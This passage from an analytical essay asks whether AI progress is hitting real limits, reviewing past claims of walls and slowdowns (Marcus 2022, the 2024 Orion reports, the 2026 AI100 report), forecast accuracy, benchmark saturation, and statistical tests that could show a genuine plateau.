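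Other limits come from the theory of computation. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and some problems, as they get larger, take impossibly long to solve exactly. Genewein and colleagues give the example of chess, in which even a superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect moves because there are too many positions to search. Approximate methods already beat every human player, so this limit hardly matters. These limits also apply to people, unless human thought involves something that no computer can imitate. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that it does, but few researchers agree.

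Nor does theory suggest a natural stopping place at human level. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the DeepMind report's authors, define the intelligence of a system as

score = sum over all computable tasks of 2^(−*K*) × expected reward

where *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so that simpler tasks count for more. The system with the highest possible score would need infinite computation, but real programs can approach it from below. The simplest ways of doing so need enormous increases in compute for small gains, so the result offers no practical recipe.

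The physical limit most likely to matter soon is the time that experiments take. Nobody can simulate a human body, an economy or the weather accurately enough to replace every experiment, and some trials have to follow patients for ten years. These delays will slow down science done by AI, but they give human scientists no advantage, because humans have to wait just as long.

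## What observations would show that a limit is real?

No known law of physics or computation stops AI at human level, so anyone who claims there is a limit needs evidence from the systems themselves. People have repeatedly announced limits since 2022. Most of their observations were accurate, but their conclusions were usually too broad.

### Marcus's wall of 2022

Gary Marcus made the best-known early claim of a limit in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, trains large neural networks. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis had given GPT-3, then perhaps the best-known AI system, the start of a story in which a thirsty person with a cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies.

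Marcus also cited a Tesla that, while driving itself, failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a computer game with a new dungeon every time, a program built from explicit symbols and rules beat the best neural networks by three to one. Research at DeepMind and elsewhere had found that models larger than GPT-3 were starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Marcus inferred that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns, and that AI would also have to manipulate symbols, as ordinary software does.

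GPT-4 came out a year later, and a reader of Marcus's newsletter cited it as a significant advance that counted against the essay. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, a narrower claim that GPT-4 didn't refute. He was also right that scaling laws are only patterns in past results, and that they measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them.

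But the evidence was too weak to support the title. Most of it was mistakes made by one generation of systems, and if there were a wall, later and larger systems would keep making the same mistakes. The findings about models larger than GPT-3 were more relevant, but they came from only a few months of research.

### The disappointing models of November 2024

In November 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were having trouble with new models. According to The Information, OpenAI's Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might not beat earlier models at programming. Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of the company's expectations and that Anthropic's largest model was late. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

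Sutskever told Reuters that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever", a narrower claim than some commentators' conclusion that AI progress as a whole was stalling. His view also suited his new company, which had much less money than its rivals.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Meanwhile, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising faster than before because of reasoning models, which OpenAI had introduced two months before the bad news about Orion. The reports were probably right that pre-training was bringing smaller gains for the money, but that was weak evidence about the gains from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

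A single weak release can mislead people too. GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and some took this as support for Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI will change the economy slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that these people might not have understood the argument. GPT-5 scored 20 points higher on the Epoch index than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about 14 months earlier. That is about 17 points a year, so the disappointment reflected high expectations more than any slowdown.

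### Stanford's AI100 report

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report, published on 10 November 2026, was written by a 12-member panel chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the panel's case that developers are short of new high-quality data and that compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel also found no sign of AI's economic impact in national statistics or companies' returns, and wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way".

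The panel's conclusion is weaker than the headline about running out of road. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a list of takeaways in which the panel says that limits on data and compute are shifting progress towards reasoning and the use of more compute at inference. The panel adds that if the recent pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five. According to Constantin's article, it also expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to play a larger part.

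Human text is finite, as the panel says, but training compute can probably keep growing at its present pace until about 2030. The lack of visible returns is weak evidence of a cost limit, because firms reorganise slowly around a new technology.

It is too early to judge the panel's conclusion by later events. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the latest time horizons from Kinniment and colleagues both came out ten days after the report, and both fit the panel's view that reasoning now drives progress. The panel warned that its report would be out of date before anyone read it. In a talk that month, announced in Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), Wooldridge discussed why the field's insiders had underestimated in 2021 how far scaling would go.

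### Forecasts that were too fast or too slow

Optimists have often been wrong as well. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) lists failed forecasts by leading researchers. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. The archive is anonymous and includes only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so it can't show how often optimists are wrong. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was wrong even though AI did become good at reading scans.

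More recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* describes a study in which experts in 2022 expected AI to win gold in 2030 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took between six and 18.

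| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
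| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 researchers, December 2024) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario widely considered extreme, was fairly accurate, as events moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. It projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

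These errors don't show that forecasters will always be too slow, because many of them probably had the same cause. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since the first reasoning models would last, and Todd says many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so forecasts on several subjects were wrong in the same direction. If the trend slowed in 2027, people who had learned to expect rapid progress would overestimate it. Todd's revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or national output by October 2026.

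### Tests that have run out of room

The best FrontierMath score rose by 54 percentage points in about nine months and can now rise by at most 6 more. A chart of the score will therefore look flat in 2027 even if models become far better at mathematics.

A measure with no upper bound can also stop being informative if too few of its tasks are still hard for the models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January forecast that the longest 50% time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. In March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because so few of METR's tasks were still hard for it. The top of that interval is 12.5 times the bottom, which is about 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the present pace. A measurement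 this uncertain could fail to show that progress had stalled or sped up for a year.

METR has since added longer tasks. To detect a limit, an evaluator needs tasks that the best models usually fail and skilled people usually complete, and must keep adding such tasks as models improve.

### How long a slowdown takes to show

Even on a good measure, scores vary from one model to the next. Suppose the Epoch index had been rising by 14 points a year and slowed to 6. After *t* years of slower growth, scores would average 8*t* points below the old trend. Suppose also that individual models' scores follow a bell curve around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, an invented but plausible figure.

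| Time since the slowdown began | Shortfall | Chance that a given model scores this low with no slowdown | Chance that at least one of ten models does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 points | 25% | 95% |
| 6 months | 4 points | 9% | 62% |
| 12 months | 8 points | 0.4% | 4% |

The four-point shortfall after six months is hard to tell from ordinary variation. Even with no slowdown, at least one of ten new models would probably score four points below the trend. The eight-point shortfall after twelve months is clearly larger than ordinary variation.

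A score 4 points below the old trend after six months is about 2.4 times as likely if the slowdown is real as if it is not, and a score 8 points below after a year is 35 times as likely. Someone who initially gave the slowdown a 10% chance should raise that to about 21% after the six-month score, or to about 80% after the twelve-month score.

A complete halt would show up sooner, because the shortfall would reach 8 points in about seven months. A milder slowdown, from 14 points a year to 10, would take two years to show up. Results from several laboratories would help. If four laboratories each released a model six months after the slowdown began, and the models averaged 4 points below their developers' past trends, that would be as convincing as one model 8 points below, assuming the variation is independent. In practice, four models provide less information than that because laboratories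 use similar methods and the same benchmarks.

### A test for each kind of limit

A claimed limit is much easier to test if the person claiming it names a measure and a date in advance. The table gives a test for each kind of limit. Its durations are rough judgements based on how noisy the measures are and how quickly methods and prices have been changing.

| Claimed limit | Observation that would support it | How long it must last | Innocent explanation to rule out | Observation that would count against it |
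|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods have stopped working | Training compute keeps rising, but time horizons and the Epoch index flatten at several laboratories | One year to notice, at least two to be convincing | The tests are too easy, or laboratories are holding back their best models | Any laboratory returns to the old pace |
| Better models cost more to train than they earn | Laboratories that could finance a larger run decide against it because the last one brought in too little revenue | Two generations of models | A market panic, a chip shortage, a law or an agreement to slow down | A larger run pays for itself |
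| AI can't learn some kind of work | The best models stay equally far below people on a fixed set of tasks while improving elsewhere | Three or four generations, including a major change in training | Nobody has seriously tried to train models for the work, or the graders have become stricter | Models get closer to the human standard with each generation |
| AI can do the work but costs too much | Cost per completed task, including checking, stays above human pay after the price of the same ability has fallen tenfold | About 11 to 18 months at recent rates | A temporary chip shortage, or firms using a more expensive model than they need | Ordinary firms get the work done for less than they would pay a person |

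The first test requires compute to keep growing at the same pace, because progress should slow if compute growth does. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to 6.3 months. A slowdown of that size would show that laboratories had run short of chips or money, but not that the methods had stopped working. The test also requires progress to slow at several laboratories, because one company can slow down after losing good researchers or choosing the wrong approach.

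For work that depends on judgement, the right comparison is between AI and people. A generality limit would mean that models had stopped getting closer to the human standard. If agents' time horizons are shorter on judgement tasks than on checkable tasks, but both keep growing and the ratio between them stays constant, then progress on judgement tasks is only lagging.

In Baig and colleagues' test of choosing between research proposals, Claude Fable 5 scored 60% and human researchers an estimated 77%. If the next four generations all scored about 60% while their Epoch scores kept rising, the case for a limit on this kind of judgement would be strong. Scores of 60%, 64%, 68% and 72% would suggest a lag. But reliably distinguishing 60% from 65% would take about 1,500 pairs of proposals for each model, if each model judged different pairs. With 100 pairs, chance alone often produces a difference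 of 5 points, so a small test could show a plateau even if models were slowly improving.

The same kind of test would work for physical tasks. A researcher could have each new generation of robots clean unfamiliar kitchens, and ask householders to grade the results without knowing whether a robot or a human cleaner had done the work. If the robots' scores stayed well below the cleaners' for several generations, even as robot companies collected far more data, that would be evidence of a limit.

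To test for a cost limit, an employer has to record the cost of checking separately from the cost of compute. In the earlier example, the bookkeeper charges $60, and the agent needs three attempts on average, each costing $20 plus $10 for checking. If the agent's price falls tenfold, a completed task drops from $90 to ($2 + $10) × 3, or $36, and the limit disappears because the agent now costs less than the bookkeeper. If checking costs $25 an attempt, the same price drop only lowers the total from $135 to $81. Even if the agent were free, checking would cost $75 per completed task. That limit would last until agents succeeded more often or somebody found a cheaper way to check their work.

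A limit that passed one of these tests might still not be permanent. The first reasoning model came seven years after the transformer was introduced in 2017, so a plateau of two or three years could just be the wait for the next good idea. A ten-year pause would matter a great deal to someone choosing a career, but it wouldn't show that human work will survive in the long run.

### The data that are missing

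Most of these tests need information that laboratories don't publish. The most useful would be records of the tasks employees give to agents, including each task's length, its result and how much help the agent needed. Naam wants every laboratory to publish as much of this as OpenAI has. A laboratory could give the same random sample of tasks to each new generation of models, so that harder assignments don't hide improvement.

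Measures of activity are a poor substitute for measures of usable work. According to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. That figure shows how heavily researchers relied on agents, but not how often the agents' work was good enough to use.

Public scores could flatten while progress continued in unreleased models. An internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so people who could test only public models had an outdated view of what AI could do. Mowshowitz noted that at Anthropic, only the internal models showed that the recent gains were more than a single jump. Public scores could also keep rising for a while after progress had stopped, if laboratories still had better models to release.

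Outsiders also rarely know how much compute went into a new model or which large training runs failed. The public learned about Orion's problems in 2024 only because employees talked to journalists. Without compute figures, outsiders can't tell whether a model is disappointing because of a limit on methods or because of a smaller training run.

Evaluators with access can fill some of these gaps. At Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on information the company had removed, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the question.

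Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, according to Newsroom America, so it should regularly report what it earns and spends. Those reports would help test whether better models earn back what they cost. They wouldn't show how much customers spend checking and correcting the models' work, which is the largest gap in the evidence on cost.
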